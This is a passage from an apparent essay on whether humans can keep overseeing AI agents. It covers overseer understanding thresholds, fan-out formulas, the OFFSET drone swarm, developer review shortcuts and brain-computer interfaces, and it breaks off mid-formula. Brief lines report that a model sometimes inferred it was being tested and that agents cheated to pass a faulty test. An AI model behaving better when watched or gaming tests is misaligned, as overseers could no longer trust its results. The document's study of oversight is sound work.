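If nobody can understand the whole system, an organisation could set a minimum level of understanding for its overseers. *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. An overseer above the threshold can find errors in work that looks plausible, figure out under time pressure how the parts of a task depend on each other, and recognise when a task should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for the lack of another.

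They propose testing these abilities without AI help, because a person who relies on an AI's explanation may be repeating it without understanding it. A software developer might have to diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review patient records that contain deliberate errors. The test covers only what oversight requires, so the developer would not need to remember the exact rules of a programming language, and the doctor could still use AI in daily work. If people fail, the organisation should redesign the system, narrow the overseer's role, add a second reviewer, or transfer responsibility to people who can exercise it, because otherwise the overseer is there mainly to take the blame.

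Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls too low, because AI hides the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that measures such a threshold. They expect overseers to be able to reconstruct enough of the reasoning to recover from a failure, though not all of it, and they don't specify how much is enough. In practice, each organisation would have to set its own standard.

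The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of whether something works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out its main mechanism in 1971. Researchers still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. Patients benefited from both drugs anyway, and a plausible theory that hadn't been tested in trials would have protected them less.

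Tested reliability is useful for overseeing AI because machines can run the tests. A person would need more than a working lifetime to do the roughly three million checks needed to catch a one-in-a-million fault, but software can do them quickly if it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Human effort then depends on how hard good tests are to write, not on how much work the AI does.

The comparison with medicines is weaker in other ways. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, but Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes inferred that it was being tested, and a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave better in tests. A drug's chemical composition also stays the same for decades, while AI companies often replace their models within months, so a model's reliability record soon becomes out of date. Even for drugs, trials before approval are not enough. The painkiller Vioxx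 went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a later trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Lin and colleagues reply, in line with Bainbridge, that a system that rarely fails leaves people unprepared when it does fail. This does not show that people would do better with a less reliable system they understood. If an AI makes one serious mistake in a million actions and an attentive expert makes one in 1,000, requiring the expert to do the work would cause far more harm.

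The two standards may fit together as they do in medicine. A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot explain exactly how it works, but knows that the effective dose is close to a poisonous one, orders regular blood tests, and recognises the symptoms of an overdose. The doctor can therefore check the treatment and knows when to stop it. Lin and colleagues ask overseers to understand the task and its limits, not how the AI model works internally. A heart specialist who reviews an AI's diagnosis needs to understand heart disease, and could meet their standard without having seen an attribution graph.

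An overseer does not necessarily need more knowledge when an AI does more of the same work. A specialist who can judge one diagnosis has the knowledge to judge a million similar ones, though not the time to examine them all. The overseer needs more knowledge when the AI takes on new kinds of work. An agent that writes code, negotiates a contract and changes a company's security settings would need an overseer who understood all three fields, or three overseers who shared the job.

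## Directing many machines at once

An overseer who knows enough to judge each machine's work still has to divide their time among the machines. Engineers call this work supervisory control, an idea the American engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop. A person sets goals, watches progress and steps in when necessary, while machines make the rapid adjustments needed to meet the goals. For example, a pilot enters a new altitude into the autopilot, which then moves the aircraft's controls many times a second. The pilot does not have to act again until the plan changes or something goes wrong.

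Because the machines handle the fast work, one person can supervise several of them. The number depends on how long each machine can run without help and how much attention it then needs.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents one person can direct without letting any of them wait too long. The usual formula is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works well unattended, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. If a robot works well for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, fan-out, the number of robots one person can direct, is 20/4 + 1 = 6. After attending to the first robot, the person has 20 minutes to attend to the other five before the first needs attention again.

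Real robots do not need help in such a convenient order. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that two may need it at the same moment, and that a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. The person may also fail to notice that a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

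If each robot waits 2 minutes on average, fan-out falls to 20/6 + 1, or about 4. Even without waiting, six robots would keep the person busy all the time, five for 83 per cent of the time, and four for 67 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

To measure how long aircraft wait for their operator, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, while the operator rerouted them when circumstances changed and, in most versions of the software, commanded them to arm and fire weapons. Aircraft spent an average of 35 seconds in a queue for the operator's attention. They lost an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not realised that they needed help, and during these lapses the operator was not working on anything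 else.

The delays cut predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The cut was 36 per cent even in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Operators struggled most with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. But failure to notice a problem caused most of the waiting in both easy and hard missions.

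Machines that signal when they need help could shorten this kind of delay, which supports Foster's proposal for rules on when an agent must stop and consult a person. These signals would not help with problems that the agent does not detect.

People also misjudge how long they can leave a machine alone. If a robot can work unattended for 20 minutes, an operator who expects five will interrupt it needlessly, and one who expects an hour may leave it stuck for 40 minutes. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested a model that separates the robot's actual ability from the person's estimate of it. The larger the gap, the further fan-out fell below its theoretical limit. The two most common earlier models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

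In most experiments, one person could effectively direct only a small number of robots individually. *Plan or not* (2014), a small study of a simulated search-and-rescue task, measured a fan-out (the number of robots one person can direct at once) of 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises early work by Olsen and Wood, which found that adding simulated robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. The limit depends on the task, and the crowdsourcing study found no such plateau in some tasks.

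How well one person can direct many machines also depends on how they give instructions. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), operators remotely helped automated vehicles that had stopped at road works. Vehicles waited longer for help as requests increased. They waited least when the operator planned a path and let the vehicle drive it.

All these formulas treat the machines as independent. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* distinguishes tasks in which the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots from tasks in which it grows faster because the operator must also coordinate them. Supervising five coding agents on separate programs is a task of the first kind. If all five edit the same program, the developer must also keep their changes from conflicting.

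### When review takes longer as agents do more

By the fan-out formula, one person can supervise more agents as agents learn to work alone for longer, but only if interaction time does not grow as well. A robot that has driven for an hour without trouble leaves little to inspect, but a coding agent leaves more code to review the longer it works.

Suppose that review time is proportional to the time the agent has worked, so that IT = k × NT. Neglect time then cancels out:

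FO = NT/(k × NT) + 1 = 1/k + 1

If checking takes a fifth as long as the work, k is 0.2 and fan-out is 6, however long the agents run.

| Time each agent works alone | Fan-out if review always takes 4 minutes | Fan-out if review takes a fifth of the working time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| 200 minutes | 51 | 6 |
| 2,000 minutes | 501 | 6 |

Longer tasks still raise fan-out a little if each task also takes a fixed amount of the developer's time. If a developer spends five minutes on instructions for every task, IT = 5 + 0.2 × NT. Fan-out then rises from 3.2 for 20-minute tasks to 5.4 for 200-minute tasks, but never reaches 6.

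Corrections make k larger. If a developer asks for two fixes and reviews everything again after each, k triples to 0.6 and fan-out falls from 6 to about 2.7, assuming the fixes take the agent little time. If an agent writes nine times as fast as a person reads, and the person reads everything, k is at least 9 and fan-out is about 1.1. The person can then supervise one agent, which spends nine-tenths of its time waiting.

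This is premise 2 of the argument against human oversight, restated in terms of time. Better agents raise fan-out without limit only if people can check more work without spending proportionally more time on it, for example by sampling a fixed number of actions.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The most impressive demonstration of one person directing many machines comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. Teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at army training sites to gather information, find a target and secure it. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm.

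The team had two commanders, who usually took turns. The commander on duty wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and could not see the real vehicles. On 16 November, one commander started with 91 real vehicles, later added 30 simulated ones, and deployed 103 different vehicles. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles working at once, all of them simulated. Both commanders were on duty for the shift with the most real vehicles, 140.

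Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise around them. Every five seconds, software combined these measurements into an estimate of overall workload. Only about 3 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates exceeded the overload threshold. On 16 November, however, 16 per cent exceeded it during the first 35 minutes, while important visitors watched and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

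These figures probably reflect changes in workload better than its true level. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers did not measure visual workload, although they expected it to be a major part of the job. They instead used average values from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and had years of practice, so the results do not show what an ordinary operator could do.

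The kinds of decisions the commander made help explain the low workload. The team wrote the mission plans beforehand and refined them in simulation. On 16 November, the commander began by loading a plan and launching its eight tactics, each of which sent several vehicles on a task such as surveying a building. Each vehicle found its own route. Later, the commander chose when to begin the next phase, freed vehicles that had blocked one another, and ordered new tactics in response to discoveries, sometimes on instructions from another team member. For most tactics, the software could pick the vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it.

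Colleagues also helped the commander by watching for danger in the field, changing drone batteries and walking through the launch area to revive drones disabled by simulated enemies.

Directing the swarm became much harder when the commander had to choose individual vehicles. During some shifts, the software could not reliably distinguish real drones from simulated ones, and a mistake might have launched a real drone near the safety crew. One commander said that whenever they had to select vehicles by hand, they "were stuck in the mud" and could not attend to anything else.

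Finding out what the vehicles had done was at least as demanding. The highest workload estimate of the exercise came while a commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been disabled. Later in the same shift, workload stayed above the threshold for more than three and a half minutes while the commander tried to find out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. The longest overload, just over four minutes, came while the commander was trying to issue orders through a failing network.

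The commanders also kept assigning tasks during one communications failure, when the vehicle positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The study measured workload, so it does not show how accurately the commanders knew what each vehicle was doing, even when the network worked.

Adding a second commander had mixed effects. On the day two commanders shared the swarm, each took half of the team's area. The one whose workload the researchers measured was never overloaded and felt less burdened than usual. The other felt more burdened, partly from having to explain actions that might conflict and work out which commander had caused events near the boundary.

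### How developers keep up with their agents

A developer directing several coding agents works without a mission plan that a team has refined in simulation. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom also worked at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. All but one used agents at work several times a week.

These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, for instance by listing things it must never delete, then worked out a plan with it and divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they caught a mistake midway, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and some found it easier to stop the agent and start again with better instructions.

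Most of the remaining effort went on reviewing finished work, and here the interviews revealed four shortcuts:

- Developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. One read the plan and the result but said of the work between them, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, summaries and the agent's reasoning for anything that looked wrong.
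- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

Each shortcut reduces review time, and so raises fan-out, but leaves the developer open to a particular kind of error. Reading a plan does not show where the agent departed from it, and the developers complained that agents went off on tangents. Tests check only what their author thought of, and in Vaid's experiments agents cheated to pass a faulty test. Skimming catches only faults that are easy to see. Reading every line in an unfamiliar language takes a lot of time but may reveal little. One developer gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, but their agreement helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

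The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can examine fully. Some developers used them selectively. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. One suggested that people could ignore the code if they reviewed its tests thoroughly enough, but this would only shift the effort to reviewing tests.

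The study relied on developers' own accounts and did not count the errors their shortcuts let through. Its participants also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to work without live monitoring.

Few studies measure how many agents one person runs at once. The best figures come from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026. During the time when at least one agent was active, six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents at once, not counting helpers that the agents started themselves. The heaviest user averaged 2.32.

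If the heaviest user was working at full capacity, a fan-out of 2.32 implies that k was about 0.76, or roughly 45 minutes of attention for every hour an agent worked. But people may run few agents for other reasons, such as having too few separate tasks. The heaviest user also saved the most time on the tasks they gave to agents. METR could not tell whether running agents in parallel caused this, and noted that the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

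Other reports suggest higher numbers but are harder to interpret. In *How engineers use AI agents today*, a survey by the software company Temporal, the median answer was five agents and the mean was 10.7, but one question asked how many agents the respondent's team was running. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* describes an interview with an Anthropic engineer who mentioned at the end that a few agents had been working for him throughout. He could evidently direct several agents at once, but he can hardly have followed them closely while he talked.

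Most developers do not seem to give agents that much freedom. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who use agents at work rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent in 2026. But only 6 per cent said they let agents work for long periods without intervening on both simple and complex tasks, while 24 per cent said they reviewed most of the work and stopped agents frequently.

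There is even less data on how much time goes into managing agents. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, cites a report by the software company Faros AI in which the time to review proposed code changes rose by 91 per cent in teams that used AI. If that figure includes time spent in a queue, it measures waiting as well as attention. Either way, the increase would reduce fan-out.

### Giving goals and knowing the results

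A recent theoretical framework makes it possible to separate the time a person spends giving goals from the time spent checking results. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, defines the leverage of a task as the human work that an agent replaces, divided by the human time it requires:

L = H / (planning time + interruption time + review time)

Suppose a person spends 30 minutes describing a job to an agent, 10 minutes answering its questions and 20 minutes reviewing the result. If the job would have taken the person 10 hours, one hour of their time has produced 10 hours of work, a leverage of 10. Loosmore argues that each task requires a certain amount of information to pass between person and agent, and that if the person leaves some of it out of the plan, they have to supply it later by answering questions or making corrections.

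Loosmore expects agents to stop asking questions as they build up a memory of past work, and people to stop reviewing the results as other agents and automatic tests take over the checking. Planning time cannot fall to zero, because every new task contains something the agent could not have known. In the example, leverage would rise from 10 to 20 if only the 30 minutes of planning remained. If the same instructions then served for 100 similar jobs, half an hour of human time would replace 1,000 hours of work, and leverage would be 2,000.

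By that stage, nobody would have looked at any of the 100 results. Leverage measures how much human time an agent saves, so it rises when people stop checking, whether or not the checks were necessary. The framework also assumes that the task succeeds, and Loosmore lists failure among the problems still to solve. No measurements support the framework yet, but it shows why giving agents goals may scale much better than checking their results.

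A rough calculation suggests that one person could direct many more agents by only setting their goals than by also reviewing their work. A 1,000-word instruction contains about 6,000 bits at the usual rate for English, so a person could dictate it in five minutes at Loosmore's limit of about 20 bits per second for speech. If each agent then worked alone for eight hours, one person could keep 97 agents supplied with goals. If the person also spent one minute reviewing each ten minutes of an agent's work, the number would fall to 10.

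The most direct evidence for such a trade-off comes from robots. In three experiments, reported in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found that one person needs group commands to manage a large team, but that these commands reduced the operator's ability to observe and direct individual machines. OFFSET fits this pattern. Its commanders launched many vehicles with a few commands but had trouble finding out what had happened to them.

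People's ability to give goals to machines has scaled further than their ability to know the results, but only for broad goals given to groups of machines that can work out the details. OFFSET's commanders could issue broad goals easily because other people had done much of the planning, and selecting vehicles one by one soon overwhelmed them. Most of METR's staff rarely ran two agents at once, so even giving goals had not scaled far in ordinary software work by early 2026.

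Some information was as easy to follow for a large group of vehicles as for a small one. The commander could always see a running count of available vehicles, which took no longer to read for 100 vehicles than for ten. The vehicles could also report what they found, because DARPA had marked every hazard and target with a printed code that a simple camera could read. In a real town, the software would have to recognise people and weapons, and Adams and colleagues expect that its mistakes could add to the commander's workload. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent of those printed codes is a reliable test, which someone has to write before the agent's work becomes easy to check.

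## Brain-computer interfaces

People direct machines with their hands and voices, and learn the results mostly through their eyes. A brain-computer interface could bypass all of these. Its most ambitious advocates think this would let people keep up with AI. If they are right, premise 4, that no augmentation closes the gap, is false.

### The case for a direct link

In 2018, Elon Musk said that Neuralink's long-term purpose was a link to the brain fast enough to make people "symbiotic with AI". Zheng and Meister quote him as saying, "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers."

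A strong version of his argument might start with an engineer who reads an agent's plan and sees at once that the design is wrong, and roughly what a better one would look like. Typing the correction takes ten minutes, during which an agent that writes 50 tokens a second can produce another 30,000. The typed version also leaves out much of what the engineer had in mind. If people think much faster than they can type or speak, an implant that transmitted the idea as it formed would make the correction earlier and more complete, and this advantage would grow as AI got faster.

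The idea has followers beyond Neuralink. Vance reports in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley use the title phrase for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. Matt Angle, the founder of rival implant company Paradromics, expects a brain link to let users query and control AI models more effectively. In a company announcement, Paradromics (2026), he calls the implant a "conduit between human intention and AI".

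All of this concerns output from the brain. Faster output would help an overseer direct agents and perhaps stop them a little sooner. It would help much less with following and understanding the agents' work, because those tasks depend on input to the brain.

### How an implant produces words

An implant needs electrodes close enough to neurons to pick up their electrical pulses. For Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, a surgeon removed a circular piece of skull and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. Other teams use small grids of needles. According to UC Davis Health (2026), a surgeon placed four of these grids, with 256 electrodes in all, in a region of Casey Harrell's brain that coordinates speech. Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

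The user then tries to speak or move. Software called a decoder counts the pulses at each electrode over short intervals and estimates which sound or movement the user is attempting. For speech, the decoder usually gives each possible sound a probability, and a language model finds a likely sentence that fits the sequence of sounds. The system outputs the result as text or a synthetic voice. For cursor control, the decoder estimates a direction and whether the user wants to click.

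The signals that a brain-computer interface records from individual neurons shift and become noisier from day to day, so its decoder gradually gets worse until someone recalibrates it. In the Russian news report *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, Antipov (2026) describes how Neuralink tried to solve this by training a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity. Neuralink said that some decoders then worked for weeks instead of days, and that some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

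### What a device records and what a person expresses

Companies can quote very different speeds for an implant, depending on what they measure. Jiang separates three quantities: what the device can record, what software can decode from the recording, and what the person selects, confirms and expresses.

The first and third can be far apart, as they are with Harrell's implant. If each of its 256 electrodes took 30,000 readings a second at 16 bits each, the raw recording would be about 123 million bits per second. Harrell's average speed in conversation was 56 words a minute, or about 4.7 bits per second at five characters a word and one bit a character, the conversion used earlier for typing. More than 99.99999 per cent of the recording never reaches the listener, and most of it is noise or unrelated to the words.

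Paradromics reports a figure for the second quantity that seems to contradict the human limits described so far. The company says its implant transferred more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds between signal and result, or more than 100 with a delay of 11 milliseconds. Researchers played tones to sheep and decoded from their brains which tones they had heard. The sheep didn't choose anything or try to communicate, so the benchmark measures how well the device can distinguish brain states. It is useful for comparing devices, but it does not show that a person could express 200 bits per second.

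### Results from people

Paralysed people have used implants to type, speak and move cursors. The table gives each text result in bits per second, converted in the same way as for Harrell.

| System | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate, imagined handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| BrainGate, imagined typing (2026) | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
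| UC Davis, speech at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Stanford, speech (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, speech (2026) | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| UC San Francisco, speech (2023) | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| Neuralink, cursor (2026) | – | 11.3 |

The BrainGate typing figure comes from the website Live in the Future, and Neuralink's typing speed comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). All the text results are slower than an advanced typist's rate of about 10 bits per second. Neuralink's goal for speech, 140 words a minute, would be 11.7 bits per second.

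The newest speech result, from Neuralink, is among the fastest, but the company has released few details. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 5.8 per cent of words wrong. 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) notes that Neuralink did not specify whether 75 words a minute was an average or a peak, or whether the participant was reading prepared sentences. The rate for free conversation could be lower.

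Neuralink's result is a clearer advance in accuracy than in speed. Stanford's 2023 system decoded 23.8 per cent of its participant's words incorrectly, with a vocabulary of the same size. At the reported speeds, that is about 15 wrong words a minute, compared with about four for Neuralink's participant.

Antipov reports that another Neuralink participant set the cursor record of 11.32 bits per second, which the company describes as better than most people without a movement disability. Tesla North gives 8 to 10 as the typical range for a mouse. This is the only result in the table where an implant outperforms healthy hands, but its bits are counted more generously. The usual test lights up one square in a grid, and a correct click counts as a choice among all the squares. With 1,000 squares, each correct click counts as about 10 bits, so the record would be slightly more than one correct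 click a second. Counting speech the same way, with all 125,000 words equally likely, would give 17 bits per word, or 21 bits per second at 75 words a minute. In ordinary work, both the next word and the next click are much easier to predict than this method assumes.

The best record of daily use is Harrell's. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years and communicated 183,060 sentences, or nearly 2 million words, according to Nature Asia's summary of a study by Card and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell recalls that the speech decoder was only half of what he needed, because he could not work independently until he could also control a mouse.

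Harrell communicated nearly 2 million words in 3,800 hours, an average of about 9 words a minute, or less than 1 bit per second. He could communicate six times as fast when he was speaking, so for most of the time the decoder's speed was not what limited him. This doesn't show that a faster decoder would be useless, because the hours also include time spent listening, reading and using the cursor.

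Implants require brain surgery, so an overseer might prefer a device outside the head. Meta's Brain2Qwerty is among the most advanced attempts to decode text this way. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the first version, in which 35 healthy volunteers typed sentences while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. The decoder got 32 per cent of characters wrong on average, and 19 per cent for the best participants. With electrodes on the scalp, which are much cheaper and more portable, it got 67 per cent wrong. Meta released a second version in June 2026. Because such a decoder reads sentences that the person is already typing, it cannot be faster than the keyboard, however accurate it becomes.

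### Whether thought is faster than speech

Zheng and Meister predict that an implant would let Elon Musk communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and that he could just as well use a telephone. They think the feeling of having much more to express is an illusion. In their view, a person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second and mistakes this for the ability to have all of them at once.

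Results from implants so far fit the prediction but do not test it well, because nearly all of these systems decode an attempt to speak or to move a hand. They bypass weak muscles but still depend on the brain's control of those muscles, which has its own pace. The results therefore do not settle whether there is a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, which Jiang considers possible.

Zheng and Meister use the game of Twenty Questions as some indirect evidence against such a stream. A player thinks of something, and a good guesser can usually identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish about a million things. The player therefore chose one of about a million things in the few seconds allowed, with no movement to slow them down, which is a rate of 10 bits per second or less. This estimate is very rough, since nobody measures how long the player needed or how many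 things they could have thought of.

Jiang's own argument is evolutionary. The largest mammalian brains are several thousand times the size of the smallest, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals, and brains have had to match it. If so, the human brain evolved to work at the speed of the mouth and hands, rather than much faster. Jiang expects real but modest gains from bypassing the body, and leaves it to experiments to determine how fast any hidden stream is.

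Paradromics disputes the 10-bit figure itself. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* counts 14 major groups of joints and assumes that each can be in one of ten positions, which a person can change ten times a second:

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation assumes that every joint is equally likely to be in any position a tenth of a second from now, whatever the rest of the body is doing. But a knee can't move that freely, and its next position is usually easy to predict from its last. The calculated rate is almost three times the rate that Oulasvirta and colleagues measured for a dancer. The company's narrower point, which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski also made, is better supported: moving a body takes more than 10 bits per second.

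The company also argues that completing a task is different from experiencing it. Its example is a carnival game in which the player sees a picture and throws a ball at the left hoop if it shows a cat or the right hoop if it shows a dog. For a paralysed player, a computer could announce "cat", the player could reply "left", and a robotic arm could throw the ball. The player would need to send only one bit, but would lose the fun of playing. This is a good reason to build richer implants for patients, but it has little bearing on oversight, because someone who reviews a program needs only to judge it correctly.

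A better reason to record more neural activity is that the few bits a person wants to send are spread over many noisy neurons, so a decoder may need a very large recording to recover them reliably. Jiang makes this point while doubting that people can ever express much more information, and Zheng and Meister's limit is consistent with it. More electrodes may therefore improve accuracy even if they don't increase speed.

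### Reading what people do not report

An implant might help an overseer even if it doesn't increase what they deliberately communicate. Jiang lists signals that a good enough recording might reveal, including signs of attention, fatigue, preparation for a movement, and the brain's reaction to an error. Machines could use these signals as soon as they appear, without waiting for the person to speak.

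The simplest benefit of a brain-computer interface is saving time. In *EEG Potentials Predict Upcoming Emergency Brakings During Simulated Driving* (2011), Haufe and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps and leg muscles of healthy people in a driving simulator. They could detect that a driver was about to brake 130 milliseconds earlier than they could from the pedal alone. At 100 kilometres an hour, this would shorten the stopping distance by about 3.7 metres. It would help someone overseeing coding agents very little, because an agent writes only six or seven tokens in that time.

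DelPreto and colleagues (2018) tested something closer to oversight in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*. People watched a robot move a drill towards one of three targets. If a scalp recording showed the brain's typical response to an error, the robot stopped, and the person selected the correct target with a hand gesture. The share of correct targets rose from 70 to more than 97 per cent.

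The participants knew which target was correct and could see immediately when the robot chose another. A reviewer's brain produces no such signal about a bug the reviewer has not noticed, though it might register something odd that never reaches awareness. Twelve of the radiologists who failed to report the gorilla had looked straight at it. Recording their brain activity might have shown some response, but nobody did so, and an unconscious response would still not identify what was wrong.

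These signals are also not the same as decisions, because a word may be active in the brain when a person is reading it, remembering it or deliberately not saying it. *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses* (Kunz et al., 2025) found that implants in the speech area could pick up some words that people only imagined, including numbers they silently counted during another task. To protect private thoughts, the researchers tested an imagined password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which the user had to think before the decoder would start. Paradromics has found different patterns for attempted and imagined speech in its first participant, which may help a decoder tell them apart.

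Suppose an overseer sees a request to delete a database, briefly considers approving it, and then decides against it. An implant that acted on the first signal would have approved the deletion. The system therefore has to wait until the person has made and indicated a decision, which brings back much of the delay the implant was supposed to remove.

### Sending information into the brain

Electrodes can also stimulate neurons, and a small current in the part of the brain that represents the hand can produce a feeling of touch in one finger. *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control* (Flesher and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. With artificial touch, his median time for a set of grasping tasks fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds.

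Artificial vision has been harder. Zheng and Meister noted in 2024 that everyone who had received an older type of retinal implant was still legally blind, and that the main companies making these implants had closed. A newer device has done better. In *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz and colleagues, 2025), 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could read noticeably smaller letters on an eye chart than before. But restoring lost sight would not help an overseer with healthy eyes.

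To help such an overseer keep up, an implant would have to let them know what an agent had done without reading about it. This is much harder than producing a sensation. Neurons for touch are arranged in a map of the body that is similar from person to person, so a surgeon knows roughly where to put an electrode for the index finger. No comparable map exists for a fact such as an agent having changed the login system. Understanding that fact depends on what the person already knows about logins, the program and the agent, and each brain stores that knowledge differently.

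Neuroscientists generally think that memories are stored in the strengths of the connections between neurons, which Zheng and Meister number at about 100 trillion. An electrode makes nearby neurons fire, but it cannot set the strength of a chosen connection, and nobody knows which connections would have to change for a person to learn a particular fact.

Jiang rejects the related idea that implants could install skills that involve the body. A pianist's brain activity is specific to that pianist's hands, hearing and years of corrected mistakes, so copying it into someone else would not enable them to play. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts or abstract ideas into the brain. Even then, an overseer would have to recall the facts and reason about them a few chunks at a time.

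### Tests in healthy people and military work

Almost everyone with a long-term implant for communication or control has lost some ability to move or speak. Neuralink's speech trial is typical. 凤凰网 reports that the company plans to enrol about six people who can no longer communicate because of ALS, a stroke or a spinal injury, and that the main outcome is the number of medical problems in the first 12 months. The trial aims to restore communication and is due to finish in October 2028, according to its registry entry on FDAAA TrialsTracker, *NCT07224256*. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore implants for voluntary enhancement once it has shown that they are consistently safe.

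The neurologist Phil Kennedy was a rare exception. He was healthy when he had a surgeon in Belize implant electrodes in the speech area of his brain in 2014. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons later had to remove the electrodes. He was studying how to decode speech and did not test whether implants help people supervise machines.

It is also unclear how long a healthy person could keep such a device. Paradromics (2026) reports stable recordings for more than four years in two sheep. That is encouraging, but an overseer's career lasts much longer, and replacing the implant would require another operation.

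DARPA, the agency behind the OFFSET swarm, has tested brain implants for controlling military machines. In 2015, its director disclosed that a paralysed woman, Jan Scheuermann, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter through an implant. In 2018, the agency announced that a paralysed man had used one to direct three simulated aircraft at once and receive signals back from them. This is the closest anyone has come to testing an implant for supervising several machines. It showed that such control was possible but did not compare it with ordinary controls. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, each person supervised four simulated aircraft with a screen and a mouse.

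The agency later funded six teams to develop devices that healthy service members could use without surgery. The intended uses included drone swarms and cyber defence. There appears to be no published trial in which a healthy person supervised machines better with an implant than without one.

### When the decoder finishes the thought

Brain-computer interfaces increasingly rely on AI to work out what the user wants. A speech decoder with a language model combines two kinds of evidence:

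p(sentence | signals) ∝ p(signals | sentence) × p(sentence)

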